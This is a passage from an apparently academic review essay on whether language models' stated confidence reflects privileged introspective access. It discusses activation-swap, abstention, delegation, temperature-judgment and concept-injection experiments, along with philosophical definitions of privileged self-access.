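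The scores might also have been high because the model gave them without first stating an answer, so a "5" might have meant certainty that the story left the matter open. The study also covers only one small model, and it tests uncertainty about what a story implies, which differs from uncertainty about whether a fact has been remembered correctly.

### What the stored evaluation could rest on

The experiments on Gemma are evidence that a model's confidence words are connected to some evaluation of its answer. Inserting an activation from another question pulled Gemma's rating towards the rating for that other question, which would not happen if Gemma produced its phrase only because people often write it in that place.

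The evaluation could still depend on public cues. In the swap experiment, Kumaran and colleagues matched donors and recipients by the length of the question and answer, but not by topic or obscurity. Questions with low ratings probably tended to be about more obscure subjects, so the transplanted activation may have carried a signal such as "few people know this", which would lower the rating just as a signal of Gemma's own uncertainty would. To separate these two signals, researchers could predict Gemma's ratings from everything an outside reader can see, then swap activations only between questions with the same predicted rating. If the ratings still shifted towards the donor's, those cues could not explain the shift.

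Sophisticated imitation would also fit the evidence, since evaluating whether an answer is right helps a network predict what people write after it. Such a network would do this as soon as the answer was complete, even if nobody asked for a confidence rating.

Another limit is that the researchers supplied the answer as text. They point out that this does not affect the activations at the newline, because a transformer computes the same activations for the same preceding text, whoever wrote it. This justifies the method, but it also means that the newline would hold the same evaluation if another model had written that answer.

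Even when the researchers supply the answer, Gemma's activations at the token before it determine how probable each possible first word is, so they contain some information about Gemma's own uncertainty about what to answer. But interventions at that token left the rating unchanged, so Gemma seems to make little use of this information. None of these experiments compared Gemma's judgments with those of an equally capable second model, so they cannot show that Gemma judges its own answers better than another model could. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the process is introspection in a stronger sense, which on some accounts would require the stored state to represent the model's own uncertainty, not just the quality of an answer.

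## Whether stated confidence follows token probability, correctness or readiness to commit

The evaluation that Gemma forms right after its answer could measure how much probability the model gave the answer, whether the answer is correct, or whether the model would keep it if allowed to withdraw it. These are usually correlated, so researchers have to look for cases where they differ to tell which one the evaluation measures.

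### Early comparisons with token probability

The first studies compared stated confidence with token probability. In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024), Ni, Bi and colleagues had four models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, answer factual questions and add "certain" or "uncertain". Across eight combinations of model and question set, the rank correlation between this word and the answer's average log-probability ranged from 0.13 to 0.38. When the researchers sorted the answers into ten bins by log-probability and compared the bins' averages, the correlation was at least 0.75 in six of the eight combinations. Stated confidence therefore tended to rise with token probability across groups of answers, but it was a poor guide to the token probability of any single answer.

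A two-word scale limits how high the correlation can go. Llama 2 wrote "uncertain" after 19% of its answers. If those had been exactly its least probable answers, the correlation would still have been only 0.68. The actual correlation was 0.24, so the scale explains only part of the weakness. *Confidence Under the Hood* (Kumar, Morabito and colleagues, 2024) also found a modest link. GPT-4 had the strongest of the models tested, with an average rank correlation of 0.42.

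Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, argued that a model equally likely to give two contradictory answers should hedge whichever one it gives. For each answer, they measured the gap between how decisively the model worded it and how consistently the model gave it. The models did poorly on this measure, which penalizes both too much hedging and too little. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, found that even strong models still often give unhedged answers that change from one run to the next.

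A weak correlation between stated confidence and token probability doesn't establish that models merely imitate confident speech, although these results are sometimes read that way. The statement may report a different internal signal. On the bus question, "Volvo Buses" had a token probability of almost zero but a P(True) of 0.98. A model that accurately reported its P(True) would look unfaithful when compared with its token probability. A strong correlation wouldn't establish that a model reports its own uncertainty either, because an obscure topic could lower both token probability and an imitated confidence figure.

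### The decision-truth gap

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compares stated confidence with the model's later behavior. The design comes from animal experiments in which a rat chooses between two options, then decides whether to wait for a possible reward or give up and start again.

The model first answers a question. In a separate prompt, it sees the question and its answer and states its confidence, either as one of ten phrases or as a number from 0 to 100. Neither prompt mentions abstaining. In a third prompt, the model sees the question and answer again and chooses between giving the answer to a user (A) and abstaining (B). The third prompt includes a warning that some questions have no correct option and that it is "better to be safe than sorry".

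Kumaran had four models answer two sets of multiple-choice questions without writing out their reasoning. One was a version of the trivia set SimpleQA with four options per question. The other consisted of science and technical questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder set with ten options per question.

For comparison, he recorded the log-probability of each option when the model first answered. Taken at face value, these figures are far too confident, so he divided them by a constant *T* before converting them back into probabilities:

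calibrated probability of the chosen option = e^(ℓ_chosen ÷ *T*) ÷ Σ e^(ℓ_option ÷ *T*)

Here ℓ is an option's log-probability, and the sum runs over all options. Kumaran chose *T* to minimize calibration error on separate questions. With *T* = 5, close to the value for Gemma 3 27B on trivia, a probability of 99% becomes 51% if the other three options split the remaining 1% equally.

The main measure is the decision-truth gap:

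gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

The AUROC for abstention measures how well a confidence signal separates the answers the model commits to from those it withholds. Kumaran argues that if a signal predicts abstention only because the model withholds answers that are likely to be wrong, the gap between its AUROCs for abstention and correctness should be near zero.

Calibrated log-probabilities had an AUROC for correctness of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the confidence phrases. The table shows the gaps:

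| Questions | Model | Answers withheld | Gap: phrase | Gap: number | Gap: log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Gemma 3 27B | 68% | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| Trivia | Gemma 4 31B | 15% | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Trivia | GPT-4o | 72% | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| Trivia | Qwen 3 235B | 9% | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 27B | 83% | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 4 31B | 6% | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
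| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 73% | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3 235B | 31% | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

The median gap was +0.13 for phrases, +0.20 for numbers and +0.018 for log-probabilities. The figure for numbers excludes Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where the model gave its confidence as 100 in over 98% of cases. In the most extreme case, Gemma 4's phrases on trivia barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.53) but did separate the answers it later gave from those it withheld (AUROC 0.80).

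The result did not depend on the warning in the abstention prompt. Without it, GPT-4o withheld 35% of its trivia answers instead of 72%, but the median gap for phrases across the eight combinations was +0.16.

### Could a noisy estimate of correctness explain the gap?

Stated confidence can predict abstention better than it predicts correctness and still be only the model's estimate of its chance of being right. Suppose a model states that estimate and abstains whenever it is below 70%. Its stated confidence then predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. If the estimate is poor, the AUROC for correctness might be 0.6, which leaves a gap of 0.4 between the two.

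Kumaran tests this explanation with a residual analysis. He treats the calibrated log-probability as the best available measure of the model's evidence for its answer, and fits a straight line that predicts stated confidence from it. The residual is the difference between the stated confidence and the line's prediction. He reasons that if stated confidence is only a noisy reading of the model's evidence, the residual is noise and should predict nothing. If stated confidence also reflects readiness to commit, the residual should predict whether the model abstains but not whether its answer is correct.

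He found the second pattern. The residual of the confidence phrases had a median AUROC of 0.64 for predicting abstention and 0.49 for predicting correctness. When he instead removed from the log-probabilities whatever the phrases could predict, the remainder still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

However, this rules out less than Kumaran claims. Noise that enters only when the model states its confidence would not predict its decisions, but in the rival explanation the model acts on the noisy estimate itself. Suppose a group of answers all have a calibrated probability of 60%, and 60% of them are right. The model's own estimate errs at random, coming out at 80% for half of the answers and 40% for the rest, and the model abstains when its estimate is below 50%. The residuals of +20 and −20 points then predict abstention perfectly and correctness not at all, even though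 the model was only estimating whether each answer was right.

Kumaran also notes that the residual's AUROC for correctness fell below 0.5 in several cases, meaning that answers with lower residual confidence were more often right. He considers this reversal decisive against the rival account, but the method can produce it. When a model gives many answers the same confidence, subtracting the confidence predicted from log-probability leaves the most probable answers with the lowest residuals, and those answers are more often right. The clearest example is Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where it stated a confidence of 100 for nearly every answer. The residual's AUROC for correctness was 0.215, about what reversing the log-probability ranking would give.

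Another of Kumaran's analyses avoids this problem. He used all three signals together to predict correctness and measured what each contributed that the others did not. Log-probabilities uniquely accounted for 42% to 87% of the variation that the signals jointly explained, while a stated measure typically accounted for 2%. For abstention, the better of the two stated measures uniquely accounted for a median of 34%, against 11% for log-probabilities. On these questions, then, stated confidence adds little to log-probabilities for predicting correctness, but a good deal for predicting whether the model later abstains. Whether this additional information reflects readiness to commit or a shared error in judging correctness remains open.

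The prompts may also contribute to the gap. The requests for confidence and for a decision both show the model its finished answer and ask the model to judge it, whereas the log-probabilities are taken before the model answers. Any quirk in how the model processes a finished answer would affect both judgments but not the log-probabilities. P(True) would be a useful comparison because it is a token probability measured after the answer. If it also had a large gap, the gap would be a feature of judging finished answers in general.

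Question difficulty does not seem to explain the link. Kumaran also controlled for how often GPT-4o answered each trivia question correctly over 20 runs, and this hardly changed how well the residual phrases predicted abstention.

### Models that reason before answering

Kumaran repeated the test with four models that write out their reasoning: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its reasoning mode. He added two harder question sets, including Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions without answer options. Accuracy ranged from 7% to 94%. The gap for confidence phrases was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of +0.16.

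The comparison with log-probabilities is less informative for these models, because an answer's token probability is often close to 1 once the model has settled on it in its written reasoning. Kumaran therefore usually measured the log-probabilities shortly before the reasoning ended. He could obtain them for only seven combinations, and stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of them. For Qwen on MMLU-Pro, the AUROC was 0.54 for log-probabilities and 0.70 for stated confidence.

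The signal used to represent the evidence is itself weak here, which makes it harder to argue that stated confidence adds nothing about correctness. The model also had its written reasoning in context both when it stated its confidence and when it decided whether to abstain, so a hesitant passage could have lowered its stated confidence and led it to abstain without any further internal signal.

### Activations and steering

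For the two Gemma models, Kumaran examined the activations immediately after the answer, where earlier work had found a stored evaluation of it. He trained one probe to predict whether the answer was correct and another to predict whether the model would later withhold it. In Gemma 4, the correctness probe reached an AUROC of 0.66 and the abstention probe reached 0.94, even though the abstention prompt came later. At the end of the question, before the options and the answer, they reached 0.53 and 0.68. Most of the information about the later decision therefore appears after the model processes the options and the answer.

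Some difference between the two probes is expected. The decision comes from the same network processing much the same text, and Gemma always chose its most probable response. Whether the answer is right depends on facts the network may not have, and a probe can't find knowledge that isn't there.

Steering shows whether such activations affect the decision to abstain. Kumaran computed one direction separating answers with high and low stated confidence, and another separating those with high and low log-probability. The two partly overlapped in Gemma 4, so he removed the shared part from the first direction and added the remainder to the activations at the end of the abstention prompt. Steering towards low confidence made Gemma abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence reduced abstention by a smaller amount, perhaps because Gemma rarely abstained to begin with.

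This is good evidence that something specific to stated confidence can influence whether a model abstains. That influence may not be readiness to commit, because lowering a model's estimate of correctness should also make it abstain. The direction specific to log-probability affected abstention too. The steering result comes from a single model, because the two directions in Gemma 3 were too similar to separate.

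### Earlier causal evidence on abstention

The study builds on *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, which let models abstain on the trivia questions by choosing a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them and was 69% accurate on the rest, compared with 64% when it had to answer every question. Its calibrated log-probability from the earlier test predicted when it would abstain, with an effect about ten times that of question difficulty, the availability of relevant Wikipedia text or features of the question's wording. This counts against the idea that the model abstained mainly because of public cues, though the measures of wording captured only 23% of the variation between questions.

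The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B towards lower or higher confidence. It abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% under the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. The researchers estimate that 67% of the effect came from a shift in probability from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26% from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

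These figures are weaker evidence than they seem because the experiment is close to circular. The researchers built the steering direction by comparing cases where the best answer was far more probable than the abstention option with cases where the margin was small, so adding that direction should reduce abstention almost by definition. The shift in probability is also nearly the same thing as the change in abstention, since Gemma abstained whenever abstention was the most probable option. Kumaran's later experiment avoids this circularity because he took his directions from prompts that did not offer abstention.

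In another test, the models had to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold, but they did not have to state that confidence. They abstained more often at higher thresholds, and GPT-4o's earlier log-probabilities still predicted which questions it would answer. But GPT-4o applied the rule loosely. With a threshold of 46%, it should have answered questions on which its calibrated confidence was 80%, yet it was as likely to abstain as to answer. Gemma mostly ignored the original instruction and needed a reworded one. A model can therefore use a confidence signal in its decisions without being able to compare it accurately with a number.

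In all four models tested, stated confidence also predicted whether a model would abstain, independently of log-probability, even though it predicted correctness less well than log-probability did. Kumaran went on to examine this finding.

### Delegation without a confidence report

Researchers can also test whether models use an internal signal without asking them to describe it. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) does this with the Delegate Game. A model first answers a set of questions alone. It then joins a team, where it can either answer each question or hand it to a teammate whose record on earlier questions it has seen. The goal is to get as many questions right as possible, so the model should hand over the ones it is likely to get wrong. The model never states its confidence, so imitating how people talk about confidence cannot directly produce a good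 score.

*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the project, covers 11 models. Eight improved their accuracy by delegating on difficult multiple-choice science questions, but only two did so on short-answer trivia. Accuracy is a crude measure here, because a model that delegates too often may not improve even if it chooses the right questions to delegate. The report therefore also gives the Matthews correlation between a model's choice to answer or delegate and whether it had answered correctly on its own. A value of 1 means the model kept exactly the questions it could answer, and 0 means no relationship.

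Most models scored above zero on every kind of question, but the highest score was 0.32. A model that can answer 50 of 100 questions and keeps 50 for itself would keep 25 that it can answer if it chose at random, and 33 if it scored 0.32.

Even this may overstate what the models know about themselves, since they could use surface cues such as the length of a question. When the researchers controlled for some of these cues, whether a model had earlier answered a question correctly still predicted whether it would delegate that question. This held for many models, and for Grok-3, GPT-4o and three others it held on all four sets of questions. The researchers acknowledge that unknown cues might account for more of the effect. Models also delegated questions that looked difficult even when apparent difficulty didn't predict their own success, which the researchers describe as a tendency to "play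 a part" rather than introspect. So imitation can affect a model's decisions as well as its statements.

### What a report of readiness to commit would mean

If stated confidence does reflect readiness to commit, a model that writes "95%" is reporting something about itself, but mostly whether it would stand by its answer, while the user wants to know how likely the answer is to be right. Kumaran calls this a partial self-report and warns that a self-report may track something other than what it appears to be about. He accepts that stated confidence carries some information about correctness, and that a poor estimate of correctness would still count as confidence.

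Simple imitation does not easily explain why a model's stated confidence predicts its own later choice. But readiness to commit may also be a learned habit. If post-training rewards caution about medicine, for example, a model may state lower confidence in its medical answers and withhold more of them, whether or not they are right. Kumaran suggests that training may reward caution in this way without tying it to correctness, though his experiments do not test this. Stated confidence would then accurately report a disposition that the model learned by copying people or pleasing raters.

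Varying the penalty for errors could help distinguish readiness to commit from a poor estimate of correctness. A higher penalty should make a model less willing to answer, but it doesn't change the chance that a given answer is right. Researchers could keep the answer fixed and mention the penalty before asking for a confidence figure. If the figure fell, it would reflect willingness to answer as well as an estimate of correctness. The two abstention studies can't show whether this would happen, because their confidence prompts mentioned neither abstention nor a penalty.

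## What privileged access means and which tests can show it

The experiments on Gemma show that stated confidence depends on internal states, but so does everything else a model writes. A report of the model's own uncertainty would differ from ordinary output if it relied on privileged access, a way of learning about the model's states that is unavailable to an equally capable outsider. Researchers define privileged access in several ways, and a report can meet one definition but not another.

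### How people might know their own minds

Privileged access is an idea from the philosophy of mind. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with hunger. You know that you are hungry without observing yourself, while other people must infer it from your face, your words or a measurement. On the traditional view, people know their own thoughts without relying on anything outside the mind.

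Other philosophers doubt that people have such a faculty. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), Peter Carruthers argues that people infer their own mental states in the same way they infer other people's. Some psychological findings support this doubt. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that people often make up explanations for their own behavior. Asher Koriat's work on memory (1997) contrasts direct access to a memory with judgment from cues. People who seem to know how well they have memorized something may be judging by how familiar it feels.

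Koriat's contrast differs from the one between private and public information, because a judgment from a cue can still rely on private information. For example, a model might lower its confidence because a name is unfamiliar to it. That cue would depend on the model's own training, and an outsider could only guess at it from how obscure the name seems.

Alex Byrne, in *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018), describes another route, in which people answer "do I believe p?" by considering whether p is true. Someone who wants to know whether they believe it is raining can look out of the window. A model could likewise find out whether it believes that BMW makes the B58 bus by considering who makes the bus. A second model that did the same would learn only what the second model believes. The first model would therefore have an advantage in reporting its own beliefs, even though it had not inspected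 any of its states. It would have no such advantage in judging whether "BMW" is correct, because the second model may know more about buses. The result of a test of privileged access can therefore depend on whether the test compares stated confidence with the model's own uncertainty or with the correctness of its answers.

### Working definitions for models

The least demanding definition comes from Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They count a model's report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini cannot do. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that the description imitates what people write about their own creative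 process.

Other definitions compare the model with an outsider. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) say a model introspects if it predicts its own behavior better than another model can, even when the other model has trained on examples of that behavior.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think a model must do more than outperform one particular outsider. Under their definition, a model introspects if it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The process need not be perfectly reliable, and the third party has no special knowledge of the situation. To illustrate the problem with the causal definition, they imagine a person who wakes up, looks at a thermometer that somebody used on them while they slept, and correctly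 reports a fever. The report is accurate and the person's temperature caused it, but anyone else could have read the thermometer.

Unlike Song and colleagues, who set a comparative standard, Aoki and colleagues set an absolute one. They say a model has "strict" privileged access to a quantity if the model can reliably recover it because its internal states encode it, but an observer who sees only the model's input and output text cannot.

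The comparative definitions leave it unclear who counts as a third party. Anyone with a copy of the model can run it on the same text and get the same activations and, if tokens are chosen without randomness, the same report. If a third party may do that, no language model can have privileged access. If the third party may use only other models, the result depends on how capable those models are and what they have learned about the first one. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out a similar problem in an experiment in which researchers trained models to weigh product features in particular ways and then asked them to report the weights. An observer can work out the weights by sampling many of the model's choices, but not from a single conversation.

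### The temperature experiment

The causal and comparative definitions give different results for a model that reports its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. The software divides the network's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If one token scores two points higher than another, the odds in its favor are about 55 to 1 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 4 to 1 at 1.5.

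Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether Gemini's temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "quivering scents" and answered "high". They accept these reports as a minimal form of introspection, because the temperature influenced the sentence and the sentence led to the report. They chose the examples to illustrate the concept and did not measure how often such reports are right.

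Song and colleagues did measure it, with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two newer Gemini models. They asked for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). Each model wrote 567 sentences, three for each combination of prompt and temperature, with 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, and judged its temperature after each sentence. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual setting.

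The researchers then took the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below, or 1.5 or above. They gave each sentence and a description of its prompt to all four models, including the one that had written it, and asked whether the temperature had been high or low. No model did better than chance, and the models' original judgments of their own sentences were no more accurate than other models' judgments. We would expect chance accuracy if the models judged by style, since each style was equally common at low and high temperatures.

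Song and colleagues say that models can appear to introspect under the causal definition while failing theirs. Strictly, the reports did badly under both, because the causal definition also requires accuracy. A model that could reliably infer its temperature from its text would meet Comșa and Shanahan's causal definition but not Song and colleagues' definition, because any reader could make the same inference. Aoki and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that an outside model can infer the temperature, but the outside models also performed at chance.

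The model that wrote a sentence could in principle judge its temperature better than another model could. The software applies the temperature after the network has produced its scores, so the setting itself never enters the activations. But if the network gave a low score to a word that then appeared in the text, the temperature was probably high. The model that wrote the sentence could compare the word with its own scores, while another model would have to rely on somewhat different ones. The experiment found no sign of this advantage, though it put the models judging their own sentences at a disadvantage. They gave their judgments at temperatures of up to 2, which can garble the reasoning, whereas the models in the second test ran at a temperature of 0. And since no model beat chance, the comparison is weak evidence about which would do better at a task that models can do.

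### Classifiers that see only the input

Singh and colleagues show that a model need not look at its activations to report a quantity that researchers computed from them. They re-examined an experiment in which Ji-An and colleagues (2025) gave Llama models short descriptions of conduct, such as telling a crying baby that one loves her. The researchers computed a number from the model's activations on each description and labeled the description 0 if the number was low and 1 if it was high. The model then saw a series of labeled descriptions and had to label new ones. It did well above chance, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

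In one version, the number came from a probe that separated ethical from unethical behavior. A model could therefore label new descriptions by guessing that the label stood for bad behavior. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe, so that its output still came from the activations but no longer had an obvious meaning. The models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

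In another version, the number came from the directions along which the activations varied most. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the vectors that represent the input tokens before the network's first layer, averaged over the description. It predicted the labels at least as well as the models did.

The same check undermined a more recent experiment, in which a prompt contradicted something the model knew, for example by claiming that Rome is the capital of France. The model had to say which of three levels described the internal strength of one of the two competing beliefs. Singh and colleagues' classifiers saw only the initial vectors for two words, such as "France" and "Rome", and nothing else from the prompt:

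| Model and belief | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the two-word classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, correct answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, false claim | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, correct answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, false claim | 42% | 50% |

The classifiers had an advantage, because their training examples came from half of a set of 900, while the models had only 30 examples in the prompt. But the original conclusion still doesn't follow, because the classifiers were only needed to show that the words themselves contain enough information to pass the test. The models may still have used their later activations. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a better version of the test might require privileged access. Measures of a model's uncertainty need a check of the same kind, such as Ghosh and colleagues' word-frequency classifier.

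Aoki and colleagues tried to remove the public cues by fixing the text. Four Llama and Qwen models had to write the same sentence on each of 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score from a probe on its activations, such as a probe for positive sentiment, and had to raise the score without being told what it measured. On the sentiment task, the probe's reading rose over the turns whether the score rewarded positive activations, negative ones or nothing. The feedback had a statistically significant effect in some settings, but the effects were small and varied between models and tasks. However, the experiment tests whether models can control their states, and a model might be able to read a state it cannot change.

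### Injecting a concept

Another test changes a model's internal state directly and checks whether the model detects the change. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several Claude models at Anthropic. He built a vector for a word such as "dust" by recording the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracting the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, he added a word's vector to the activations at one layer, from just before the question through the end of the reply.

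A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, identified the right concept, and reported the thought before mentioning the word. The last condition excludes cases in which the model writes about dust and then infers the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

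Lindsey also ruled out some simple explanations. Injection did not make the model more inclined to answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so a general bias toward "yes" does not explain its reports of detecting a thought. The model also still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials when the prompt let it talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so it did not need to report a detection in order to talk about the injected concept.

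Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing how a model judges its own answer. The model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but Lindsey forced its reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident. If he injected the vector for "bread" while the model read the sentence, before the forced reply, it more often claimed the word as intentional. Injecting it after the reply didn't have this effect. The model therefore seems to draw on its state from before the answer when it judges whether the answer was its own. Lindsey recognizes that it might also work out afresh what it would have said, using its altered reading of the sentence. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, changing Gemma's activations just before the answer had no effect on its confidence rating.

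Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed and that injection puts a model in an unnatural situation. No base model he tested reported injections correctly more often than it gave false alarms. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, likewise found that detection is strongest when a model speaks as its post-trained assistant character. If the ability is real, pretraining on human text is apparently not enough to bring it out.

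### What the reports of injection respond to

Later experiments with open models suggest that such reports often reflect something less specific than a particular thought. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B and measured how far this moved its answer towards "yes". When they injected concepts at the first layer and the highest strength, the model detected injections with 97% accuracy, after correction for its usual preference for "no". But the same injections moved its answers by almost the same amount on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. A general shift towards "yes" therefore explains the whole effect in this model, unlike in Lindsey's.

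Hahami and colleagues then used a task in which saying "yes" doesn't help. They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, up to 83% of the time. Both abilities disappeared when the concept was injected in later layers. A change in the first few layers is similar to a change in the words, so the model may have found the affected sentence much as it would find a sentence with a strange word in it.

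Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on two much larger open models, with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3 235B reported an injection on 54% of coherent trials and Llama 3.1 405B on 32%, and neither gave a false alarm on the few dozen trials without one. They named the right concept far less often, at most 14% of the time at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" in three quarters of cases, whatever the injected concept. If Qwen could read the injected concept, its wrong guesses should at least have been related to it. When the injection stopped before the reply began, Qwen detected it almost as often but mentioned the concept much less at later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

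Lederman and Mahowald also asked Qwen whether a different model had received an injection. At many layers, it answered yes about as often as when asked about itself. Even at one of the better layers, it sometimes answered yes when asked whether it felt as though it had hands (29%) or whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow (16%). It reported injections in itself more often than it answered yes to any of these other questions, so the two researchers think some real detection remains.

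Singh and colleagues tested whether the reports depend on an intervention in the activations. They added a "gaslight" condition, which left the activations alone but used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the original task, but they also often reported an injected thought on the gaslight trials. Neither of the two available answers described these trials well, so the researchers added a third option for manipulation through the text. Llama then performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly reported no intervention.

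This is good evidence that these models' reports follow a general sense that something is unusual. It is weaker evidence about what they can detect in themselves, because they also failed to report an instruction that was visible in the text. A capable outside reader would have identified the gaslight trials from the text alone. Claude might do better, but Singh and colleagues had no way to inject concepts into it.

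A general sense that something is unusual can still involve privileged access. When researchers inject a concept, the prompt stays the same, so someone who reads only the prompt cannot tell these trials from ordinary ones. Singh and colleagues accept that the experiment meets their first condition for introspection, which is that the task must require privileged access. They object that it doesn't meet their second, which they call second-order computation.

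### Two meanings of "second-order"

In Fleming and Daw's work and in the tests on Gemma, "second-order" meant a separate evaluation of the finished answer. Singh and colleagues require a second-order state to represent something about another of the system's states, such as that an answer came from guessing.

A network can have the first kind without the second. The state that Gemma stores after an answer might mean "this company probably makes this bus". That would be a separate evaluation of the answer, but it would be about the bus and the company. A state that meant "I was torn between two companies" would be about Gemma's own processing. Either state would lower stated confidence when the answer was doubtful, so we cannot tell from the confidence figures alone which one Gemma has.

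Accurate reports of injection don't establish privileged access either. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations become unusually large. Its reports could be reliable and would depend on an internal state, but the system would not need to represent that state as its own. Lindsey similarly requires the model to register a fact about its state internally before reporting it, and he says his experiments give only indirect evidence that this happens.

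Singh and colleagues suggest three kinds of further evidence. The state should respond to the full range of cases it supposedly represents, the network should use it as information about its own processing (for example, to hedge), and researchers should be able to separate it from the cue that normally triggers it. They admit that philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another, so this evidence would not be conclusive.

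The second condition matters little to someone who uses stated confidence to decide which answers to check, because a simple rule that reliably detected the model's uncertainty would serve just as well. Privileged access matters more for explaining where stated confidence comes from. If an outside reader could work out everything that the stated confidence conveys, then public cues are enough to explain it.

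### What a confidence report would have to pass

Each definition leads to a different test of stated confidence:

| What the definition requires | Test for stated confidence |
|---|---|
| An accurate report that the state helped cause | The figure matches a measured internal state and changes when researchers change that state |
| A better prediction than another model's | The figure predicts the model's behavior better than a second model trained on that behavior |
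| More reliability than any outside method of equal or lower cost | The figure beats every such method, including simple classifiers |
| A state that readers of the text cannot recover | The figure reflects differences in uncertainty that leave no trace in the text |
| A representation of the model's own state | The figure depends on a state that represents the model's uncertainty and not just the difficulty of the question |

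The causal test is the easiest to pass. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could write several answers hidden from the user, see how similar they are, and report its uncertainty accordingly. The report would be accurate, and the model's uncertainty would have caused it. But anyone who could see those answers could make the same comparison, and Lindsey's definition excludes reports that a model infers from its own output. The steering experiments on Gemma address the causal half of the test. To address the other half, researchers have to say which state the confidence figure is supposed to describe.

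Song and colleagues' definition limits how much computation a competing method can use. Suppose that a model's stated confidence predicts whether its answers are right with an AUROC of 0.75. A word-frequency classifier reaches 0.68, a second model of the same size that reads the same question and answer reaches 0.72, and agreement among ten sampled answers reaches 0.80. The stated confidence passes because it beats the first two methods, and sampling is outside the limit because it needs about ten times the computation. If the second model reached 0.77, the stated confidence would fail. The definition doesn't specify how to count the computation used to train the second model, or whether a record of the first model's past mistakes would count as special knowledge.

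A model might predict whether its answers are correct better than an outsider can because it knows more about the subject, rather than because it has privileged access. A fair test therefore needs an outsider that is at least as good at answering the questions. To find out whether the model reports its own uncertainty, researchers could also compare its stated confidence with the spread of its sampled answers.

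The last two tests require something like concept injection, but with uncertainty injected instead of a concept. Researchers could disturb the activations that a model uses to recall a particular fact until its sampled answers to a question about that fact vary widely. With the disturbance still in place, they would show the model the same question and its original answer, and ask how confident it is in that answer. The text would be the same as before the disturbance, so an outside reader would have no reason to change their estimate, and a drop in the model's stated confidence would have to come from its internal state. The model might still lower its stated confidence in response to any disturbance, as in the gaslight trials. To check, researchers could disturb the activations for an unrelated fact equally strongly. If the stated confidence reflects uncertainty about the answer, it should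 not change.

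## Whether a model predicts its own behavior better than another model can

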